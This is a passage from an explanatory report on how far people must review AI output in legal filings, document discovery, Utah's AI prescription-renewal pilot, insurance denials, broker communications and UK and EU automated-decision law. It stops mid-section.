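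Lawyers who buy specialist software still have a duty to check its output. Legal research tools that look up real documents before answering gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer tools may well do better than those tested, but even a much lower error rate would cause trouble. If 2% of citations were wrong, a brief with 30 of them would have a 45% chance of containing at least one error. Checking ten at random would leave a 33% chance of an error among the other 20. Checking all 30 would take two and a half hours at five minutes each.

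Some courts now explicitly require filers to verify their citations. In Pennsylvania, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga requires anyone who drafts with generative AI to certify that they have verified "each and every citation" as Rule 11 requires. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 so that filers must verify that their authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately.

### The wrong draft in JMOR

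Three months later, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, in *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), applied that rule to a lawyer who said he had checked everything. He had asked the court to review an order setting aside a default (a ruling against a party who fails to respond). His petition stated that the court had often granted such reviews, and it cited an invented decision of that court. In fact, the court had no jurisdiction. It dismissed the petition on 30 June and ordered him to explain himself.

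The lawyer replied that AI software normally researches and writes his first draft, and that he then verifies every citation and revises the text. He said he had done so here and had removed all the fake citations, but had opened the wrong version while making his last edits and so filed the AI's original draft. The judges did not decide whether this was true. They held that filing the wrong draft "does not excuse the failure to verify" the citations in the document he filed, and referred him to the Florida Bar, which can discipline lawyers.

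If his account was accurate, the review worked and the error still reached the court. Hopkins concludes in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back* that approval should belong to a specific version, so that nobody can replace the text unnoticed after someone has checked it. A law firm could lock the file on approval, or record a digital fingerprint that changes with any edit and refuse to file a document whose fingerprint doesn't match. Any later edit would require a new approval.

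The same fault could occur in our firm if a case handler corrected a letter on her screen and the system posted the original. If that happened to 5% of corrections, the firm's full review would still find 70 of the 100 wrong letters, but only 66 or 67 customers would receive a corrected one. A test that measured only whether reviewers noticed planted errors would miss the problem.

The Florida judges also faulted the lawyer because the version he meant to file, which he had sent them, didn't mention the case law against him, settled since 1979. They treated this omission as a breach of his duty of competence. Checking each citation in a draft can't reveal an authority that the draft omits. To find one, a lawyer has to research the legal question separately instead of starting from the AI's answer.

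Checking against outside sources also helps with documents that look authentic. Hopkins describes *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had not made them. The opposing lawyers ordered an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. Reading the false transcripts more carefully would probably not have been enough to expose them.

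### Technology-assisted review and the elusion test

In a lawsuit, each side usually has to hand over relevant documents, including ones that harm its case. American lawyers call this discovery and English lawyers call it disclosure. Reading a million emails and files at 50 an hour would take 20,000 hours. Technology-assisted review, or predictive coding, reduces that work by having software rank the documents.

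Lawyers first label some documents as relevant or irrelevant. The software learns which words and other features tend to mark relevant documents, then scores the rest. In the older method, lawyers train it in rounds until the ranking stops improving. In a newer method, called continuous active learning, they read the highest-ranked documents first, and each label updates the ranking. They stop once they are finding few relevant documents, and leave the rest unread.

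To estimate what they have missed, the lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents. This is an elusion test, and the share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate. Suppose they read the top 200,000 of a million documents and find 40,000 relevant ones. They then read 2,400 of the 800,000 discarded documents and find 24 relevant ones.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
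| Elusion rate | 24 ÷ 2,400 | 1% |
| Relevant documents missed | 1% × 800,000 | 8,000 |
| All relevant documents | 40,000 + 8,000 | 48,000 |
| Recall, the share of relevant documents found | 40,000 ÷ 48,000 | 83% |

With a sample of this size, the true recall could plausibly be between 77% and 89%. Reading the sample takes 48 hours, compared with 16,000 hours for the whole discarded pile.

A low elusion rate can be misleading when relevant documents are rare. If the lawyers had found only 2,000 relevant documents and the elusion rate were 0.25%, they would have missed another 2,000, and recall would be 50%. They should therefore report recall as well as elusion, and look at what the sample contains, because 24 routine invoices matter much less than one email in which a director admits the fraud.

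Recall also depends on how many relevant documents the lawyers recognise when they read them. If they recognise only 80%, there were 50,000 relevant documents in the top pile and 10,000 in the discarded one. The lawyers identified 40,000 of those 60,000 in the top pile, so recall is 67% instead of 83%.

Having people read every document would not guarantee a better result. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, 2011) compared technology-assisted review with full manual review, using data from a US government-sponsored evaluation. Technology-assisted review found about 77% of the relevant documents on average, and people who read the whole collection found about 59%. Cormack had helped develop one of the systems, so he had an interest in the result, but the evaluation's organisers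 had set the tasks.

### How courts came to accept sampling

Before any court had approved predictive coding, an American court penalised a party for not sampling in *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008). The case concerned privilege, the right to keep confidential communications with one's lawyer from an opponent. The defendants had considered an agreement that would let them take back privileged documents handed over by mistake, but dropped it when they got more time to review the files. They then screened the searchable files with about 70 keywords, but still gave the plaintiff 165 documents that they later claimed were privileged.

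Magistrate Judge Paul Grimm held that the defendants had lost any privilege over the 165 documents. They had not shown that the people who chose the keywords were qualified to design such a search, and they had not sampled the files it cleared to test its reliability. The plaintiff, not the defendants, had noticed the mistake. A sample might not have caught all the privileged documents, but it could have shown that the keywords were inadequate before the defendants handed over the files.

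Later that year, Congress adopted Federal Rule of Evidence 502, which generally preserves privilege after an accidental disclosure if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. The official notes to the rule say that screening with advanced software may count as reasonable steps. Many lawyers still read documents individually for privilege, because an opponent can't forget what it has read.

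In 2012 Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved predictive coding in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a discrimination case with about three million emails. The last step of the protocol was to check a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents for relevant ones that had been missed. By 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Peck considered it settled that courts would let a party use the method if it wanted to.

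The High Court in London approved predictive coding, which both sides had agreed to use, in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016). About three million documents remained after duplicates were removed. Under current rules for the English business courts, parties with more than 50,000 documents are expected to explain a decision not to use technology-assisted review. The Civil Justice Council notes that people test and validate AI in this work, but that no one needs to review every document in the final set. It had not heard of any dispute over this use that required a court to intervene, but it foresaw arguments about whether a party must reveal its prompts, its tests and the documents used for testing.

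### Formal Opinion 512 and later guidance

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), extends this reasoning to other legal work. Under the opinion, the checking required for competence depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts may not need to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller subset, comparing each contract with its summary, and found the summaries accurate. A lawyer may also need to check less when she has good experience with a tool designed for legal work.

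The ABA doesn't say how large the subset should be. If a lawyer tests 60 summaries and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three, or about 100 wrong summaries in a set of 2,000 contracts. That may be fine for a first impression of a company's obligations, but it is much less acceptable if a buyer will pay for the company on the assumption that none of its major customers can cancel. Results from short English leases are also weak evidence of accuracy on long French supply contracts.

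The ABA is stricter about court filings. Lawyers must review AI output, including its analysis and citations, before submitting it to a court, and correct misstatements, misleading arguments and any failure to include controlling authority. The lawyer in *JMOR* would have failed this standard even if he had submitted the draft he intended to.

The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own rules for lawyers. In Opinion 705 (2025), the Texas bar's ethics committee similarly advised lawyers to verify generative AI output before relying on it.

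Courts disagree about whether lawyers should also declare that they used AI. The federal court for northern Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of a brief. The Civil Justice Council was unconvinced that England needed such a rule, because AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software and judges would have to decide which uses counted. It also worried that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software.

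The Council kept to that position in its final report in October 2026. It recommends no general declaration for legal arguments and leaves lawyers responsible for their accuracy, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Lawyers would not need permission to use AI either, as Carolino (2026) reports in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*. The Council wants a new practice direction (instructions that supplement the court rules) to clarify lawyers' duty to verify. Guidance on disclosure would wait for a separate review.

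The proposal for witnesses is stricter. A witness of fact would have to declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statement, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts “should have to declare AI use”* (2026). More review can't fix a statement that AI has influenced, because the evidence is supposed to be in the witness's own words. If an AI changes "I think the light was red" to "the light was red", a witness may read the sentence, agree with it and sign. Experts could use AI but would have to say enough about it for the court and the other side to test their evidence.

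### Why the standards differ

The wording of the American rules only partly explains the difference. Rule 11 excludes discovery, but the separate discovery certificate under Rule 26(g) also requires a reasonable inquiry. In *Da Silva Moore*, Peck pointed out that no lawyer could honestly certify a search of three million emails as complete, and that the rule did not require lawyers to certify completeness for such a search. What counts as reasonable depends on how the output will be used and the consequences of an error.

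A search narrows a pile of documents so that people can examine the important ones. Lawyers use a brief to tell a judge what the law is, and the judge may rely on it. In May 2026 a Californian appeal court reversed the judgment in *H. C. v. Contreras*, a case involving invented case law. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as the users of AI in that case. An invented precedent that gets into a judgment can affect people outside the original lawsuit, and lawyers in other cases may cite it.

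Courts can also accept a known rate of missed documents more easily than a known rate of invented cases. Both sides can discuss whether 83% recall is enough for the money at stake, and the opponent can ask for another search. Nobody could sensibly agree to let 2% of the authorities in a brief be false. Checking every citation in a brief is affordable because there are perhaps 30, and a lawyer can check each one definitively in minutes. Reviewing every one of a million emails would cost far more, and reviewers would often disagree about which are relevant.

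The required level of review can therefore change when a lawyer uses the same output for a new purpose. A lawyer who has tested 60 contract summaries may rely on the other 1,940 to decide which contracts to examine first. If she later tells a court what one of those contracts provides, she has to read that contract.

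## Rules in medicine, health insurance and finance that set the level of review

Courts usually decide after the event whether a lawyer or other deployer checked the AI's output enough. In parts of medicine, health insurance and finance, regulators set the level of review in advance, in a law or a licence. Breaking such a rule helps a claimant prove carelessness. A deployer that followed the rule has a stronger defence, but a court may still find that reasonable care required more.

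### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic's AI system. A patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). State law normally reserves the decision to renew a prescription for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a rule for a limited trial if the agency that enforces it agrees.

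The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although the title calls it a draft. The system confirms the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the old label or bottle, and checks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network of pharmacy records. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

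The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it | Full review |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | Retrospective review |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Sampling |

Published accounts disagree on the limit for phase one. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts it at 250 patients, while JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* puts it at 250 renewals for each class of drug. The signed agreement sets it at 250 patients in total, but the state later changed it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions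 within that group and with the Office's approval.

The other conflict is about phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the 1,000 patients in that phase. The 10% figure fits only phase three, where it is the top of the range.

Moving group by group requires much more full review. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, including heart drugs, eye drops and psychiatric medicines. If those are the groups, doctors must approve at least 2,250 renewals in advance, 250 per group, before the whole list can leave phase one. The change also means that good decisions about safer medicines, such as allergy tablets, can no longer end advance review for riskier ones, such as blood thinners, as they could have under the original rule.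 Still, 250 renewals is a small sample. By the rule of three, a group with no harmful errors in 250 renewals could still have a harmful error rate of about 1.2%.

### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026, when doctors were still approving every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97%. Doctors considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 cases, those percentages give roughly the following numbers:

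| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first doctor didn't accept it, the second did | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor accepted it | 22 |
| AI escalated the case and the doctor agreed that it should | 193 |
| AI escalated the case and the doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

According to TechTarget, the first doctors who disagreed did so because they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The second doctors apparently saw only these disputed renewals, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, which makes the 97% figure more favorable to the AI. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, State of Utah officials reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

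*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says the review "looks very reasonable." The results suggest that the AI seldom recommended something doctors would reject outright. But they don't show what share of the AI's errors the doctors caught, because nobody knows how many recommendations were wrong. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, the sample was small, and automation bias may have made the reviewers more willing to agree. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. A doctor who reads only the AI's interview can't notice a bad kidney test result that the patient didn't mention.

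The limited evidence on harm was reassuring. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, and Doctronic had rated the cases in which its system and the doctors disagreed as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system.

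Officials welcomed the AI's caution. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could spare patients many of the 87 unnecessary escalations, but the system would probably also approve some of the 193 requests that doctors agreed should be escalated. If the company changed the threshold after a group of medicines had left phase one, no doctor would see the extra renewals before they reached the pharmacy. It would be safer to treat the retuned system as a new process and return it to full review.

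### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

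The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that the programme already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was reviewing every refill decision. This was a reasonable answer in April, provided the doctors were examining the cases properly. It would not justify phase three, in which no doctor would read at least 90% of renewals, either before or after they went to the pharmacy.

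Two weeks later, the state offered a defence that relies less on full review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that doctors' offices often process renewals from a queue, with limited attention to each patient's recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already dispense some emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. The alternative to the AI may therefore be close to nominal review by a busy human. The Office conceded, however, that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service is for.

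The Office considered requiring access to health records, or a free video appointment, for renewal. It decided only to encourage them, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure. Nonalgorithmic notes that both need blood tests for safe use.

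For some riskier medicines, the Office proposed rules that would apply in every phase. Before renewing a blood thinner, the system would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and send the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any question. The patient would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and twice a year after that. This is flagged review, and the drug's potential for harm is part of what triggers it. The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list.

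### Liability for a wrong renewal

The agreement protects Doctronic and its doctors from some action by the state, but not from lawsuits by patients, who keep whatever claims they would otherwise have over a wrong renewal. Each prescription the AI renews goes out under a licensed doctor's name. Utah's licensing division has agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient.

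Her claim would probably depend on the phase. In phase one, she could accuse the doctor who approved the renewal of malpractice. In phase two, a doctor might read her case after she had collected the tablets, recognise a dangerous interaction and fail to warn her, which would be a separate act of carelessness. In phase three, usually no doctor would have reviewed her case, so she would have to base her claim on the company's choice of drugs, its escalation rules or its response to errors found in earlier samples.

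Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). The signed agreement doesn't list insurance among the company's obligations, but the state's FAQ now describes malpractice cover or self-insurance as a requirement for every company in the programme. A policy makes a successful claimant more likely to be paid, but it doesn't settle whether the company owes patients the duties of a doctor. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

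The company's terms of service could also make it harder for a patient to get compensation. The May memorandum quotes a clause saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and criticises a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. The Office proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals, and it now tells patients in its FAQ that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Yet according to Nonalgorithmic's summary of an article published in JAMA Internal Medicine on 31 August, the terms still capped damages, denied a doctor–patient relationship and required individual arbitration.

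### The pilot in autumn 2026

Patients made 2,317 refill requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to state data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety. That is a little over 2% if the doctors reviewed only the completed renewals, close to the 3% that neither doctor accepted in the first five months. Doctronic still cites 97% agreement and no adverse events. The state is checking the data with ten volunteer clinicians.

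The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. But if each group of medicines needs 250 completed renewals, at most two groups could have qualified for phase two by the end of September, because there had been fewer than 600 renewals in total. The agreement's first year ended in October, and any extension needed a new decision by the Office. In mid-November Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available.

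In October, Utah went beyond refills by adding three pilots, one of which lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). At first, two independent doctors must approve each of these prescriptions. The company can apply to move to retrospective review only if doctors and the AI agree at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed none of the conditions that should stop it. Later, doctors must review a sample of at least 10% of cases a month, and a severe adverse event returns the system to full review.

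Whether Doctronic's results would pass a 95% agreement test depends on how the regulator defines agreement. They would fail if the regulator counted only the first doctor's opinion, and pass if either doctor's approval were enough.

### Rescreening cervical smears

For over three decades, US law has required laboratories to spot-check cervical smear tests, in which a technician looks through a microscope for abnormal cells. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 after newspaper reports that overworked technicians were missing cancers. Under the regulations that followed, a senior specialist must confirm every slide on which a technician finds an abnormality. A supervisor or experienced colleague must also rescreen at least 10% of the cases that technicians considered negative.

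The rescreened cases must include some chosen at random and some from women with a higher risk of cervical cancer. The laboratory can't report those results until the second reading is complete. The rule therefore combines review of flagged cases with a sample of unflagged ones, much like the combined design for our firm's letters.

Rescreening, like our firm's random sample, directly protects only a few people. It is more useful for finding technicians who miss too much, and the laboratory must compare each technician's results with its overall figures.

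Other parts of the regulations cover the quality of the first reading. A technician may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows nearly five minutes each. Technicians also take an annual test on slides with known answers. When a woman turns out to have cancer or a severe precancerous change, the laboratory must recheck her negative slides from the previous five years. Very few rules on AI review limit the reviewer's workload in this way. Our firm's employee handles 500 letters a day, five times the number of slides a technician may examine.

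In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AutoPap, a device that ranked Pap smear slides by risk. It could clear as many as a quarter of the slides without human review, and it selected at least 15% for a second review.

A laboratory that ignored the 10% rule would have broken federal law, but a patient could still have difficulty proving that the violation caused the harm. Our firm's customers would have the same difficulty if a random sample were missing.

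### Independent review and the definition of a medical device

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, it must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
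- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she isn't meant to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. For the last condition, the agency recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how they tested it. The doctor should also be able to see which facts about the patient mattered and which were missing. A program that recommends a lower dose could meet this condition if it shows the patient's kidney result and the relevant guideline, but probably not if it displays only "reduce dose".

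The FDA also treats software for urgent decisions as a device because a doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time to examine the reasoning behind a recommendation. The 2026 guidance is more relaxed than the 2022 version about software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

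The exemption depends on what the software is designed to let doctors do, not on what they actually do. A transparent program can therefore stay exempt even if a doctor accepts all of its advice with only nominal review. Software that fails another condition is a device no matter how carefully doctors review its output, so an AI that reads mammograms is a device even if two radiologists check every image. Exempt software reaches the market without FDA review, which arguably gives doctors more reason to check its advice.

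Doctronic's system is hard to fit within the exemption because it deals directly with patients, and in phase three no doctor would review the basis of most renewals. The FDA has nevertheless signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah says its agreements change only state rules and leave the FDA's powers intact.

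### Cigna's batch denials and laws that require a clinician

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system checked each test or procedure against the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it justified. The system grouped the mismatches into batches, and a doctor signed the denials, allegedly without opening the patients' files.

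Cigna disputes this account. It says the system uses simple sorting technology, not AI, and covers low-cost procedures, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody is refused care. This defence is reasonable if a simple rule decides every claim, because a doctor could spend a day examining the rule and then safely apply it in a second. But that works only if no fact in a patient's file could change the answer.

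In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). The judge dismissed some claims in March 2025 and let others continue. The plan terms left decisions on medical necessity to a medical director, and the judge considered it plausible that Cigna had broken them by relying on the system. He did not decide whether the allegations were true. Another judge allowed contract claims for a similar reason in a Minnesota case over UnitedHealth's use of an algorithm to limit nursing care. UnitedHealth's documents had described its clinical staff and doctors as making the decisions.

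Several states now require a clinician to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, and each law's wording determines whether a signature is enough. Under a California law in force since January 2025, AI may not make these denials. A licensed professional must decide after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances, which a doctor is very unlikely to manage in 1.2 seconds. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas prohibits firms that review claims from using an automated system to make these denials, even in part.

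None of these laws sets a minimum review time, so an insurer could use doctors who approve denials after a glance. Proving this would usually require the insurer's own computer logs, the reported source of the 1.2-second figure. State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work. Data protection law raises similar questions about whether human involvement is meaningful.

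These laws generally let insurers approve claims automatically. That makes sense because a wrongful approval costs the insurer money, while a wrongful denial may leave the patient without treatment. Automatic approval is riskier for prescriptions. Doctronic's system approves renewals by itself and refers uncertain cases to a doctor, but a patient who gets a dangerous renewal has no reason to complain until she becomes ill.

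### Messages from brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokers under government supervision, has separate rules for messages to many customers and messages to a few. Under its Rule 2210, a written message that goes to more than 25 ordinary investors within 30 days is a retail communication. A qualified supervisor, called a principal, must generally approve it before the firm uses it, with exceptions such as posts in interactive online forums. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, which the firm can review according to risk.

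A broker may therefore read some correspondence afterwards, selecting it by keyword, at random or both. Random selection alone isn't enough, because the broker's procedures must cover sensitive subjects such as complaints and instructions to move money. If it doesn't read all correspondence before use, it has to train its staff and check that they follow the procedures. FINRA also requires a record of who reviewed a message, when, and what the firm did about any serious problem. Its rules state that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review".

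FINRA reminded brokers in a 2024 notice that its rules are technologically neutral, so the same rules apply whether a person or an AI writes a message. Under its guidance, a chatbot's messages may fall into any of its categories of communication, depending on their nature and who receives them. In its oversight report for 2026, FINRA suggests that firms keep records of prompts and outputs and have people check the outputs, and it warns about AI agents that act without human approval.

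These categories are hard to apply to AI-written messages. Suppose a broker wants to tell 10,000 customers about a fund. If it sends everyone the same newsletter, a principal must approve the text. If an AI writes each customer a different message, the broker might argue that it has sent 10,000 pieces of correspondence and only needs to review a sample. That argument is weak if the messages differ only in the customer's name, but it is harder to judge when the AI varies more of the content.

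FINRA's lighter rule for correspondence makes most sense when a careless employee can mislead only a few people at a time, but an AI model that writes to every customer can repeat the same false statement about fees 10,000 times. A cautious broker would have a principal approve the factual claims and standard passages in advance, restrict the AI to them, and sample the finished messages to check that it used only those. A customer generally can't sue just because the broker broke a FINRA rule, but she can use the missing approval as evidence that the broker failed to supervise.

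## Which human review stops a decision about a person counting as automated

FINRA's categories apply only to brokers, but data protection law covers almost any organisation in the UK or the EU that makes decisions about people. When a computer alone makes an important decision about someone, that person has extra rights, and in the EU the decision may be illegal. These rules don't apply if a human was genuinely involved in the decision. Our firm therefore needs to know whether its review counts as genuine involvement, even if every letter it sends is correct.

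*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the restriction on fully automated decisions about people to a 1978 French law, which barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. The EU adopted a general version in 1995. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

### Article 22 and the UK rules that replaced it

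Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of a similarly significant effect are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

EU regulators read the article as a prohibition with three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Lower cost alone doesn't make automation necessary. Under the regulators' 2017 guidelines, a large number of cases can sometimes make it necessary, for example when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job.

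The UK kept Article 22 after Brexit but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR. The new articles generally allow automated decisions if the organisation provides certain safeguards.

| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
| When a decision is solely automated | The text gives no definition, so regulators and courts supply one | When there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it |
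| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a chance to contest the decision, where the organisation relies on contract or consent | The same three, plus information about the decision, for every significant automated decision |
| Health data and other sensitive categories | Explicit consent or substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a contract or law combined with a substantial public interest condition |

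UK organisations also can't rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes Parliament has approved in advance, as the legal basis for an automated decision. When they assess human involvement, they must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. With Parliament's approval, ministers can specify in regulations which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

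Wrongly believing that staff are involved in decisions is a more serious mistake in the EU, where a firm with no exception to rely on may have made thousands of unlawful decisions. In the UK the firm could have made the same decisions lawfully with safeguards, but a firm that makes this mistake probably hasn't set them up, so it would be in breach there too.

The EU rule may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of permitted cases instead of a prohibition, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments agreed their position on the package in October 2026. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position.

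### The ICO's five criteria

The most detailed account of the UK test is the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), dated 31 March 2026. The ICO was still consulting on the draft in June, and in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, it called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". The March draft therefore appears to be the latest version, and the ICO could still change it. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on the subject, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

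Some outputs don't count as decisions by the system. If a business doesn't accept a certain payment card, software that rejects the card is only applying a rule that a human made. Our firm could probably say the same of a letter that refuses a refund because the customer asked after the 30-day limit, but it couldn't say so of one that refuses a flood claim because the system found the customer's account implausible.

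The decision must also be significant. Losing an £80 refund makes little difference to most customers, but the ICO lists denial of insurance as a financial effect that may qualify. Because the same decision can hurt one customer much more than another, the ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to every customer unless they can confidently tell which customers are significantly affected and which are not.

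The ICO has five criteria for judging whether a human was meaningfully involved in a significant decision. They aren't exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply them to every decision she makes about a person.

The reviewer must assess the decision before the organisation applies it to the person, while she can still change it. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system sets credit limits in real time and whose staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. Those decisions have no meaningful human involvement. For the same reason, our firm can't count a review that starts with a complaint as meaningful human involvement.

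**The review must be able to affect the outcome.** Our firm would fail this requirement if the system posted each letter after an hour whether or not the case handler had finished reviewing it, or if it posted the original after she had corrected it.

The reviewer must have the discretion and authority to reach a different answer from the system's. A case handler who needs a manager's signature every time she disagrees with the system has little authority, and even less if the manager usually sides with the system.

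The reviewer needs enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Nobody can fully trace how a language model reached a particular answer, so under a strict reading of "logic", most decisions that use one would count as automated even if a person reviewed them. The ICO more likely expects her to know what information the system uses and what mistakes it tends to make, such as misreading the flood exclusion.

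The reviewer must consider the data and factors behind the decision. At our firm, this means looking at the customer's file and the policy as well as the finished letter.

In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager looks at the records and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this simple review as meaningful involvement, although the manager started from the system's flag. The case is easy because the manager can understand all the data the system used. A prediction about the employee's future productivity would be much harder to check, which is why the ICO tells organisations to look critically at profiling.

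The ICO doesn't count designing or building the system as human involvement, because that happens long before any decision about a particular person. Typing in a customer's details isn't enough either if the system then decides alone. The ICO also tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved.

None of the five criteria sets a minimum review time or catch rate. A conscientious reviewer can meet all of them and still miss 30 of our firm's 100 wrong letters. But a reviewer who spends twenty seconds on each letter could hardly have read the customer's file, so they would fail the last criterion.

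### The criteria applied to each level of review

The ICO rejects ad hoc spot-checking because some decisions will go unchecked, and those have had no meaningful human involvement. The same reasoning applies to a carefully designed random sample. A sample of 500 letters may give the firm an accurate estimate of its error rate, but nobody has considered the claim of a customer whose letter wasn't in it.

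If every letter contains a significant decision, the criteria divide our firm's 10,000 letters as follows.

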